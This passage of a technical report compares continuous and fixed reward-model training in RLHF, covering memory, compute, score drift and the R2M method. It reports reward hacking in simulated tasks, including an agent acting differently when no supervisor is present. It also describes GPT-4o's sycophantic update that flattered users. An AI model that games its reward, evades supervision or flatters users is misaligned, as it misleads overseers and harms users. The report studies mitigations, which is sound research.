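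The difference is larger when a judge has to solve a problem to know which answer is right. In *HRLAIF* (2024), labels from GPT-3.5 were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Labelling such prompts in several stages improved overall accuracy by 9.75% and raised the price only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 for a prompt with nine answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled comparisons as examples.

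The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Bias is the worse problem in a long training run. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but if a judge always prefers confident answers, every update reinforces that preference in the reward model. Continuous training with an AI judge keeps the reward model close to the judge as the policy changes, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. Lambert notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well.

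A developer with a fast AI judge may not need a separate reward model. *RL in the Wild* (2025) mentions that some developers use a stronger language model's judgement directly as the reward, to avoid the "substantial cost" of training a reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared the two approaches using a labeler the same size as the policy, and people preferred the policy trained with the direct reward 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. A separate reward model is then useful mainly if it takes less computation to run than the judge, since it has to score every rollout.

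### Memory for a second trained network

A network that only scores answers needs its parameters in memory. In the usual 16-bit format these take 2 bytes each. Training the network takes much more, because Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps several other numbers for every parameter. Mixed-precision training, in which most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, typically stores the following:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes for training | Bytes for scoring |
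|---|---|---|
| 16-bit parameter | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 0 |
| 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 | 0 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 0 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 2 |

The 32-bit copy is needed because one update often changes a parameter by less than 0.1%. A common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so it would round such a change away. Adam uses the two running averages to decide how far to move each parameter.

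Training a reward model with 70 billion parameters takes 1,120 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, while scoring takes 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. With 80 GB GPUs, training needs at least 14 and scoring needs 2. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradient, which can add considerably to the total.

Training the reward model takes eight times as much memory as keeping it fixed, but the policy already needs this much, and developers who used PPO trained a second network as well for years. *RLHFSpec* (2025) describes the standard arrangement of four models, in which the policy and the value network train while the reward and reference models stay fixed. If all four have 70 billion parameters, they need 2 × 1,120 + 2 × 140 = 2,520 GB. GRPO has no value network, so a GRPO run with a continuously trained reward model needs 2 × 1,120 + 140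 = 2,380 GB, slightly less than PPO with a fixed one. This is 70% more than the 1,400 GB that GRPO needs with a fixed reward model.

The reward model can also be smaller than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of up to 175 billion parameters. Training a reward model of that size takes about 96 GB of memory, compared with 2,800 GB for the largest policy. However, Gao and colleagues found that policies could train for longer against larger reward models before quality fell.

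Memory is a much stronger objection when the reward model is generative and writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In one test in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 30-billion-parameter generative reward model. Training that reward model as well would take 480 GB of memory, more than four times the 112 GB needed to train the policy.

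Renting the extra hardware still costs far less than buying human labels. If each of the 3,125 updates takes five minutes, the run lasts about 260 hours, and twelve additional GPUs at $2 an hour would cost $6,250. Even if activations doubled the number of additional GPUs, they would cost less than a tenth of the $134,000 for human labels.

### Refitting from scratch

The computing cost of retraining depends mostly on whether each refit starts again. Suppose a developer collects $\tau$ batches of labels in each of $K$ rounds and refits the reward model every time on everything collected so far. Round $k$ processes $k\tau$ batches, so the total is

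$$\tau(1 + 2 + \dots + K) = \frac{\tau K(K+1)}{2}$$

An incremental method trains on each batch once, so it processes $\tau K$ batches in total. Refitting processes $(K+1)/2$ times as many. With $\tau = 400$, the interval Asghari and colleagues used, and eight rounds, refitting processes 14,400 batches instead of 3,200, or 4.5 times as many. Splitting the same labels into 80 rounds of 40 batches raises the ratio to 40.5, and refitting after every batch raises it to about 1,600.

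"Prohibitive" is a fair description of that extreme, but the extreme is unnecessary. Taking one gradient step on each new batch updates the reward model just as often and requires the fewest resources under the formula.

OpenAI's remark that refitting is easy holds up for its own system. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarisation reward models 20 times from scratch, on up to 60,000 labels. If they began with 10,000 labels and spaced the refits evenly, the reward models processed about 675,000 labels in total, or 2.7 million answers at four answers per label. The policy produced 2 million answers and trained on each four times, so policy training processed 8 million, about three times as many as all the reward-model fits combined. But OpenAI assumed that the number of labels would always be small, which is no longer a safe assumption now that AI judges can produce labels cheaply.

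In the periodic schedule of Asghari and colleagues, the policy also restarts in every round and trains for one batch for every label collected so far. Policy training, which includes generating answers, therefore grows by the same factor of 4.5. They call the approach "computationally onerous", and policy training probably accounts for more of that burden than reward-model training does. Continuing from the previous policy would avoid the extra computation, but Wolf and colleagues found that it could carry damage from one round into the next.

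At this interval, Asghari and colleagues' continuous method generates roughly three times as many answers as periodic retraining, so the factor of 4.5 is not the saving for the whole system either. The continuous method samples sixteen answers to each of 128 prompts per update, or about 6.6 million over 3,200 updates. In a periodic round, by their description, the policy generates two answers to each prompt, or about 1.8 million over eight rounds, plus 0.4 million for labelling. They used the extra computation to get more from each label, which is sensible when people supply the labels, but their results do not show that continuous training uses less computation overall.

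### Adding a changing reward model to an asynchronous system

The simplest reinforcement-learning systems generate answers, score them and train on them in turn, so most of the hardware sits idle until the longest answer is finished. Newer systems increasingly run these stages at the same time on separate GPUs, as *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes. Copies of the policy keep generating answers while the trainer works, and they receive new parameters after each update.

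Some answers then come from an older policy than the one learning from them. *DORA* (2026), which describes one such system, gives every policy a version number $v$ and sets a limit:

$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy in training, $w_i$ is the policy that generated answer $i$, and $K$ is now the largest permitted gap. With $K = 4$, version 100 can learn from an answer by version 96 but not from one by version 95. According to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, if the training algorithm doesn't account for old answers, they can bias the updates and even make the policy collapse.

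A fixed reward model fits into this arrangement easily because it always gives the same answer the same score. If the reward model changes during the run, each score also needs a version number. Suppose GRPO samples four equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores two of them 1.0. An update then raises all its scores by 0.5, so it scores the other two 1.5. The group's average is 1.25 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so the first two answers get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1, and the policy learns to prefer the second pair only because they finished later.

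This can easily happen in a system that scores each answer as soon as it is complete, as Zhao and colleagues describe. The remedy is to wait until the whole group has finished and score it with one version of the reward model. With an ordinary reward model this adds little time, since each score takes a single pass through the network. A generative reward model may take longer to write its judgement than the policy took to write the answer, so postponing the scoring could leave GPUs idle.

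Updated parameters also have to reach every GPU that does the scoring. Sending them through a storage system, the traditional method, is slow. *Laminar* (2025) reports that for a 32-billion-parameter model, preparing one 4 GB piece took about 8 seconds and moving it over an ordinary network took another 10 to 20. If all the pieces moved in parallel and training waited for them each time, 3,125 updates would add about 16 to 24 hours to a run. *RLHFless* (2026) notes that this synchronisation becomes slower and more expensive as developers add copies of the model.

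Faster ways to move parameters already exist because the policy's parameters must be moved too. Laminar sends parameters directly between machines' memory over a fast network. PivotRL, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps a copy of every model in the cluster's ordinary memory, from which any GPU can load one within seconds. Zhao and colleagues give a speed of 50 GB per second for such a network, so a single link could carry a 140 GB reward model in about 3 seconds. PivotRL writes the new policy to this store after each training step and overlaps most of the transfer with the next step. It never writes the generative reward model, which stays frozen, but the same write operation could store a new one.

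Scheduling is harder to extend to a reward model that is still training. A PivotRL run divides its GPUs among three jobs: generating answers, scoring them, and training the policy. The system moves GPUs between jobs as demand changes, and on 128 GPUs this increased throughput by 1.5 to 2.05 times over fixed allocations. Training the reward model would be a fourth job, with its own optimiser data to preserve whenever a GPU switched jobs. The problem is simpler in *G-Core* (2025) and *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which can load the policy and a generative reward model into the same GPUs in turn. *WeChat-YATT* describes the overhead as normally negligible but warns that it can accumulate into a bottleneck. A reward model in training has up to eight times as much data to move on each swap as one used only for scoring.

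Recovery from a crash also becomes more complicated. With a fixed reward model, the system restores the policy and reloads the same reward-model file. A changing reward model needs its own checkpoints. For 70 billion parameters, the 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages come to 840 GB. Each checkpoint has to be from the same point in training as the policy's, and the system has to record which labels it has already used and which are still with labelers. If the policy is restored to update 900 but the reward model to update 950, the run continues from a combination that never existed before the crash.

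Continuous training would also prevent developers from sharing one reward model across simultaneous runs. A fixed reward model can serve any number of runs, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used a shared GPU service to score answers for its experiments. A continuously trained model adapts to a single policy, so ten experiments would need ten reward models.

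Developers of production software have had to do little of this work so far. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training loop that synchronises only the policy's weights and gets the reward from the environment. A team that wanted a reward model that changes during training would have to extend such a system itself. The team could reuse much of the code for transferring and versioning parameters, but faults would be as hard to trace as Ziegler and colleagues found them.

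### Compared with the cost of generating rollouts

Generating answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, because the policy produces them one token at a time. *RLHFSpec* reports a share of more than 68.4%, and *Part II* more than 70%. Scoring and training are much faster per token because they process all the tokens of a finished answer together.

Asghari and colleagues' method gives a concrete case, since their policy and reward model each have about 9 billion parameters. In one update, the policy generates 2,048 answers and the reward model scores them. The policy then trains on about 512 answers, and the reward model trains on 128. As a rule of thumb, training on an answer takes three times as much arithmetic as reading it once. If the answers are equally long, and leaving out the prompts and the KL penalty, the work in units of one reading is:

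| Operation | Answers | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Scoring | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Training the policy | 512 | 1,536 |
| Training the reward model | 128 | 384 |

Training the reward model adds about 7% to the arithmetic needed for the rest of the training run. The reward model is trained only on labelled answers, which are far fewer than rollouts. Its share of the running time should be even smaller, because generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

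That share will increase as generation becomes more efficient. *Olmo 3* (2025) made training up to four times as fast by sending new parameters to the policy's copies without interrupting them. Suppose generation takes 70% of a run, and training the reward model adds 5% to the run's length. If generation becomes four times as fast, the run without reward-model training shrinks to 47.5% of its former length, and the same reward-model training adds about 11%.

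Continuous training is too expensive if the whole system stops for human labelers after every small batch, or if the reward model is retrained from scratch at each update. It can also be too expensive when a generative reward model is several times larger than the policy, or when one fixed reward model would have served many experiments. For a short stage like DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps with preference rewards, building and debugging the system could easily cost more than the training.

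When a long run uses AI labels, or human labels that arrive while training continues, and its reward model is no larger than the policy, the claim that continuous training is too expensive is mostly unsupported. The added computation is modest, and the memory is comparable to what PPO's value network already required. Engineering time is the least certain expense, because none of the systems papers cited here estimates it and a laboratory that trains many models could spread the work over all of them.

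## Why training can become unstable when the reward changes

Besides the cost of updating a reward model, developers worry that a policy can't learn steadily from a reward that keeps changing. They use "instability" for at least four separate problems. The units of the score can drift. The policy can train on scores from an outdated version of the reward model. The reward model can learn from corrupted feedback and begin to reward an exploit. Developers can also lose the ability to tell whether the policy is improving. The first two are mostly bookkeeping problems and are easy to fix. The other two are harder because solving them requires trustworthy judgements from outside the training loop.

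### Drifting score units

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. If an update adds 2.5 to the score of every answer to a prompt, the loss stays the same, so training on the labels doesn't correct the shift. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call two reward models equivalent if they differ only by such a shift for each prompt. They prove that PPO can still make different updates with equivalent reward models because of its value network.

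Suppose the policy gives answers A and B to a prompt equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. A well-trained value network predicts 0.5. After an update, the reward model scores A and B 3.5 and 2.5.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the update | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, with a value network predicting 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score after the update | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Advantage, with the value network still predicting 0.5 | +3.0 | +2.0 |
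| Advantage over the group average of 3.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The value network's estimates for both answers are 2.5 too low, so PPO raises the probability of the worse answer whenever the policy samples it. GRPO's updates don't change, because it subtracts the group's average score, which shifts by the same amount as the individual scores.

The shift adds noise to PPO's updates without changing their average direction. The policy can be described by one number, the log-odds of giving A rather than B. At even odds, a sample of A changes this number by half its advantage, and a sample of B changes it by minus half its advantage. Before the reward model changed, either sample raised the number by 0.25. Afterwards, A raises it by 1.5 and B lowers it by 1.0, so the average is still 0.25, but half of the updates go the wrong way. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes a related problem in long answers. A single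 score for the whole answer affects every token's advantage, so with an imperfect value network the advantages often all have the same sign, and the updates become noisy and unstable.

In theory, training should still produce the same policy. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) restates a result from the work on DPO that equivalent reward models, which differ only by a constant for each prompt, have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. The constant adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, so it doesn't change which one is best. However, real training takes a limited number of noisy steps and may never reach that optimum.

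The damage from the noise depends on how quickly the value network catches up. Suppose each update removes a tenth of the network's error. After a sudden jump of 2.5 in the scores, it needs 22 updates to bring the error below 0.25. If the scores instead rise by 0.02 per update, the error levels off at about 0.2. These rates are invented, but many small adjustments probably disrupt PPO less than an occasional refit with a new random head, which can move the scores by any amount.

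Developers can avoid the problem by training on differences between scores. Wu and colleagues' method weights each update by the difference between two answers' scores, so any constant added to both scores cancels. On dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained with this method to those of the PPO model in 57% of comparisons. Their reward model was fixed, so the experiment shows that the method works but doesn't measure how much drift would have hurt PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model to compare every pair of a prompt's rollouts. Asghari and colleagues use the predicted probability that one answer beats the other, minus one half.

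Cancelling the constants is not enough to make continuous training stable. Asghari and colleagues report that the win rates of earlier online algorithms dropped after a while. They prevented this drop by adding a small positive number to each learning signal.

Another approach is to train the reward model to predict numerical ratings, which fixes the units of its scores. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that this training penalizes any shift away from the ratings, so the scores for each prompt stay anchored. But good ratings are hard to get. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores, so they chose comparisons instead.

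### Changes of scale and the KL penalty

Multiplying every score by two does affect the Bradley-Terry loss. Doubling a one-point lead raises the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer from about 73% to 88%. The labels therefore limit the scale, but only loosely. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, it can reduce its loss further just by spreading the scores out, so repeated training on the same labels tends to inflate the scores. The scale can also grow for a good reason, such as clearer differences between the newer answers.

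In either case the KL penalty weakens. If the scores double, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The factor of two outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best, so the policy trains as though the developer had halved $\beta$. Under the straight-line approximation that Anthropic's researchers used, the reward rises as $ad$ and the policy settles at $d = a/(2\beta)$. Doubling $a$ doubles $d$ and quadruples the KL divergence, so a policy that would have settled at 100 nats moves toward 400. The developer hasn't changed any settings, and the reward curve seems to improve.

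The usual remedy is to normalise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues did this after every refit, calculating both statistics from the starting model's answers. This prevents a general shift or stretch, but a single average over all prompts can't correct shifts that differ between them. If the scores for one prompt rise by 2.5 and those for another fall by 2.5, the average stays at zero and the value network's predictions are wrong for both. The standard deviation can also change on the current policy's answers while remaining at 1 on the starting model's.

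GRPO normalises rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt, so shifting or stretching all the rewards in a group has no effect. However, this gives small differences the same weight as large ones. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become advantages of −1 and +1, just as scores of 0 and 5 would. A slight change in the reward model after an update can reverse a gap of 0.01, and the advantages then push the policy just as strongly in the opposite direction.

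For some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues also adjusted the penalty automatically to keep the policy at a target distance:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative error in the distance, limited to 20% either way. They introduced the rule because runs with different random seeds ended at very different distances. It would also compensate for a change in the scale of the scores, but slowly, because $\beta$ can rise by at most 2% per adjustment. If the scores suddenly doubled, restoring the balance would take about 35 adjustments, and the policy could overshoot its target in the meantime.

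### Outdated scores

When rollouts wait in a queue before training, the reward model can change after it scores an answer but before training uses the score. The effect depends on whether the same version scored every answer in a group.

Suppose the reward model overrates flattery, scoring a flattering answer 2.0 and a plain one 1.0, until new labels lower the flattering answer's score to 0.5. If both answers are in a group and still have their old scores, the flattering one has an advantage of +0.5. With current scores, its advantage would be −0.25. Training therefore keeps reinforcing flattery until the old scores have cleared the queue. The old scores delay the correction but don't undo it, and using only scores that are at most four versions old would limit the delay to four updates.

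Scoring responses in the same group with different versions of the reward model is worse, because the policy can then learn from a ranking that no single version would produce. PPO is less affected by this within a single prompt, but its value network learns from the scores of several versions and so predicts a score that none of them would give.

There is little evidence on this problem. Developers of asynchronous systems have mostly studied old rollouts rather than scores from outdated reward models. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for example, describes some runs that start no new groups of rollouts while an existing group lags too far behind, and others that drop late groups. These rules limit the age of the rollouts, but they wouldn't catch a recent rollout scored by an outdated reward model.

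The remedy is to score the policy's answers only after each reward-model update, as Asghari and colleagues do. *The Flip Side of RLHF* uses a similar order. At each step, it uses the reward model's scores to sort the policy's answers into good and bad examples, then trains the reward head on them. Next, it trains a second output, the value head, to match the group's new average score, so the baseline keeps up with the reward. The policy receives its rewards only after both updates.

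An asynchronous system can do much the same by storing the text of each answer and scoring it again just before the update. With an ordinary reward model, this at most doubles the scoring work. A generative one has to write a new judgement each time, so accepting slightly old scores may be more practical. Four small reward-model updates on 64 labels each will rarely change a score by much. After a refit from a new random head, the old scores are on a different scale, so the system should replace every score in the queue.

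### Learning the exploit

Updating a reward model can correct its errors only if the new feedback is right. If the policy finds behaviour that earns good feedback without being good, a reward model that keeps training will learn to reward that behaviour.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied this problem in seven simulated tasks, none of which involves language. Four are set in small grid worlds and three use robots, and each has a flaw that rewards the agent for the wrong behavior. In one grid world the agent should push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives five points whenever the agent presses it. In the robot-arm task, holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps gives a bonus of 50. The reward model learned to predict the environment's rewards, so it had no preference labels.

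Opryshko and colleagues first trained the reward model on clean data. They collected this data from versions of the grid worlds with the flaw removed and from random robot movements, which were unlikely to trigger the bonus. In one comparison, they then froze the reward model and let the agent keep learning from its predictions instead of the corrupted reward. They explain that they had to freeze it because a reward model that kept learning from everything the agent experienced would have learned to predict the bonus.

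Freezing worked surprisingly well. In five of the seven tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained on the intended reward. It failed in the other two:

- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a cell that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A supervisor was always present in the clean data but only half the time in the real task. The frozen reward model did not generalise correctly, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the intended reward.
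- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The agent's observed reward rose above anything it could have earned honestly, while its true performance fell. The researchers' own method avoided this, but they had given it access to the true state of the world, so they don't regard the comparison as fair.

Freezing the reward model also failed badly in one of the ten runs with Ant, a four-legged robot, although the average for that task looked fine. In an ordinary case of overoptimisation, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model, and the predicted reward rose far beyond any achievable level while the agent's real performance collapsed.

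Opryshko and colleagues' method lets the reward model keep learning but screens what it learns from. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. The current reward model and value network score both copies, and the method discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores worse. In all seven tasks, the agent did about as well as one trained on the intended reward. The check made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks. It also depended on the clean data, and in the box-pushing task an agent without any did no better than one with no protection.

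A version that needed less compute, which compared the agent before and after a single training step, didn't reliably prevent the exploit. The agent's behaviour changed only after its value network had begun to assign the exploit a higher value, and by then the reward model also scored it higher. Continuous training of a language model's reward would also proceed in small steps, so a developer who checks only the latest step could miss a gradual change. It would be safer to compare the latest reward model with one from much earlier in the run, on answers that trusted people have judged. Training two copies of a large language model for every suspicious label would take far too much compute.

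Differences in feedback explain why these results seem to contradict those of Asghari and colleagues, who did better with continuous updates, and of Ibarz and colleagues, who saw persistent exploitation in Atari games only after feedback had stopped. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators could see the agent misbehaving and mark it down, and Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to supply labels and to define success. In Opryshko and colleagues' tasks, the feedback rewarded the misbehaviour. Updating therefore helps when new feedback is more reliable than the old reward model's predictions about new behaviour, and hurts when it is less reliable.

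Feedback on a language model's answers can correct the reward model or reinforce its mistakes. A person who notices padding in a long answer gives a useful correction. In 2019, OpenAI's labelers preferred copied sentences, so the reward model learned the same mistake each time it was refit. A language model usually can't change its own labels directly, as an agent might by pressing a button, but it can learn to write answers that win approval from hurried labelers or an AI judge.

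### Losing a constant yardstick

Developers watch the average reward to see whether training is working. Once the reward model changes, that average reflects changes in both the policy and the reward model. If the average rises from 1.0 to 1.4 while the reward model's scores for the same old answers rise by 0.6, the policy has got worse relative to those answers. The average can also fall while the policy is improving, if the reward model has just learned to penalise an exploit that the policy is gradually abandoning.

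When the reward model changes during training, a developer can't choose the best checkpoint by its reward, because each checkpoint was scored by a different version of the model. Comparing runs with different settings is also hard because each run ends with its own reward model, which adds to the debugging problems that Ziegler and colleagues described. Scoring all the checkpoints with the final reward model makes the numbers comparable, but the policy has trained against similar versions of that model and may have learned to exploit its errors.

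A separate evaluation that stays the same throughout the run avoids this. Asghari and colleagues used a fixed simulator to judge whether each policy's answers beat the original model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. They also saved the parameters of their fixed-reward baseline every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on another 1,000 prompts, rather than the one with the highest reward.

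Ziegler and colleagues did something similar with human labelers. Throughout a run, they sent labelers sets of four answers, two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and tracked how often the current policy won. They could then add these labels to the reward model's training data, so the measurements were not a separate expense. Such a comparison loses precision as the policy improves, because a policy that already wins 96% of the time has little room to show further gains. Adding a stronger fixed model to compare against later in the run solves this, as long as the policy is compared with both models for a while.

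Evaluating a policy on new prompts doesn't make the evaluation independent of the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a training recipe for open models, reports checking the reward-model score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. This check can reveal whether the policy has learned something specific to its training prompts, but not whether the reward model is wrong. Scores are comparable across steps because the recipe uses an existing reward model without retraining it. If the reward model changed during training, the check would need a frozen copy to keep scores comparable.

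### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Problems caused by a changed reward can get through extensive release checks, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

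OpenAI describes changing the mixture of rewards between releases and doesn't say that any reward model was learning during the run, so this was not a case of continuous reward-model training. OpenAI also doesn't give the weights in the mixture, but a simple example shows how such a change could work. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus $w$ times the user-feedback score, and that flattery lowers the primary score by 1 and raises the user-feedback score by 2. Flattery then changes the total reward by $2w - 1$, so it increases the total reward when $w$ exceeds 0.5.

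With continuous training, the same thing could happen without anyone choosing a new weight. At $w = 0.3$, flattery lowers the policy's reward by 0.4 points. If the user-feedback score came from a learned model whose scale doubled during the run, flattery would raise the reward by 0.2 points. Developers who combine several reward models therefore need to normalise each one separately.

OpenAI's checks before release included automated evaluations, tests by its own experts, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to rely on the automated evaluations and A/B tests, and released the update. It changed the model's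 standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its A/B test measures, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please users in the moment should do well on a test of whether users are pleased. A fixed evaluation therefore also has to measure something different from the reward. The expert testers came closest to providing this. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns like theirs block a release even when the A/B results look good, and it has added evaluations for sycophancy.

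### Collapse under a fixed reward model

Supporters of continuous training can reply that training against a fixed reward model also collapses, only later, and the evidence largely supports them. One of Opryshko and colleagues' Ant runs collapsed against a frozen reward model, and the gold score of Wolf and colleagues' policies fell below zero after long training against a single one. *The Flip Side of RLHF* attributes such failures to the policy drifting beyond the reward model's training data.

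*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the standard method may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels and training time. All the labels describe the starting model's answers, so adding more makes the reward model more accurate on answers unlike those the policy now produces. The paper proposes refitting the reward model in stages as the policy changes.

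The case for updating the reward model is weaker in short runs, because a developer with a fixed reward model can stop before output quality declines. With a changing reward model, a bad batch of labels or a jump in the reward's scale can cause trouble at any time, and a stopping point that worked in one run may not suit the next. A fixed reward model is therefore safer for a run of a few hundred steps. Over several thousand steps without a verifiable reward, the policy will probably start producing outputs that a fixed reward model can't score reliably, so the risks of updating are easier to justify.

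## Updating only a small part of the reward model

Nearly all of a reward model's parameters are in its underlying language model, not in the reward head. A developer can therefore avoid most of the memory use of full training by freezing the language model and training only the last layers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, an ICML 2026 paper from Beihang University, ByteDance and other institutions, proposes a method of this kind called R2M. It needs no new preference labels because the reward model ranks the policy's answers itself. It is unclear whether a reward model can learn anything about human preferences from its own rankings.

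### How R2M scores an answer

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. An ordinary reward model passes the last token's last-layer hidden state to the reward head, which computes the score. R2M adds a second input, the policy's last-layer hidden states for every token of the prompt and answer. These change as the policy trains, so the researchers expected them to contain information about distribution shift that is missing from the text alone.

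A cross-attention module combines the two inputs. Let $H$ be the reward model's hidden state for the last token and $h$ the policy's hidden states, with one row per token. The module computes

$$q = HW_q,\quad k = hW_k,\quad v = hW_v,\qquad \hat H = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)vW_o$$

The four $W$ matrices are trainable, and $d$ is the module's internal width. The module compares $q$ with each row of $k$ to give every token a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the rows of $v$ and converts the result to the reward model's width.

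The reward head receives a mixture of the original hidden state and the new one:

$$H_{\text{fin}} = \omega(t)\,H + (1-\omega(t))\,\hat H,\qquad \omega(t)=\max\!\left(\tfrac12\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}+\tfrac12,\ \Omega\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the start, $\omega$ is close to 1, so the scores are almost the same as the original reward model's. The policy's hidden states then gain influence until $\omega$ reaches its minimum, $\Omega$. The researchers used an $\Omega$ of 0.6 for Llama 3 8B, so the policy's share reaches 40% a little before the halfway point and stays there.

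If the policy and the reward model both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers and the module has an internal width of 2,048, each matrix has 4,096 × 2,048 entries. The four matrices together have about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the reward head adds only a few thousand. At 16 bytes per parameter, training them takes about 0.5 GB of memory, compared with 128 GB for the whole reward model.

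Moving the policy's hidden states can be a larger burden than training the module. The hidden states for a 512-token answer take about 4 MB in 16-bit numbers, so a step with 512 answers produces about 2 GB. If the two models run on different machines, all of this data has to cross the network. The researchers propose keeping a copy of the module beside the policy and sending only one hidden state per answer in each direction, which would reduce the traffic to about 8 MB per step.

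R2M freezes the rest of the reward model for two reasons. First, the reward model's language model learned general representations from a very large amount of text, whereas the reward head learned only from preference data and is probably the weaker part. Second, earlier work found that retraining just the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust. Those findings support R2M's choice of which parameters to train, but they don't show that the reward model can supply its own labels.

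### What the reward model trains on

After each policy update, R2M collects the policy's latest hidden states, which policy training has already computed, and uses them to score each group of answers again. It treats the highest-scoring answer $y_w$ as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer $y_l$ as rejected. The loss for a group of $K$ answers is

$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha)\big[-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big] + \alpha\Big[-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\log p_j\Big],\qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}\right)$$

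with $\alpha = 0.3$. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on that one pair. The second is the entropy of the group's scores after a softmax has turned them into probabilities, and it is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The researchers added it because a policy's answers become more alike late in training, which leaves their scores bunched together, and they intended it to widen the gaps.

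As written, the entropy term can't widen all the gaps together, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Doubling every gap leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two answers, the standardised scores are always −1 and +1, so the entropy is constant. With eight answers, the entropy is about 1.75 nats when four share a high score and four share a low one, and about 1.06 when one answer scores higher than seven equal ones, so the term favours a single standout answer. It could still widen the gaps if the software treats the average and standard deviation as constants when computing the gradient, but the paper doesn't specify this.

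### R2M's results

For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. One of their algorithms was RLOO, which resembles GRPO but uses the average score of the other answers in a group as each answer's baseline. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares each answer with a reference model's. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. For summarisation, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

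| Reward model, with RLOO | Dialogue, length-controlled win rate | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
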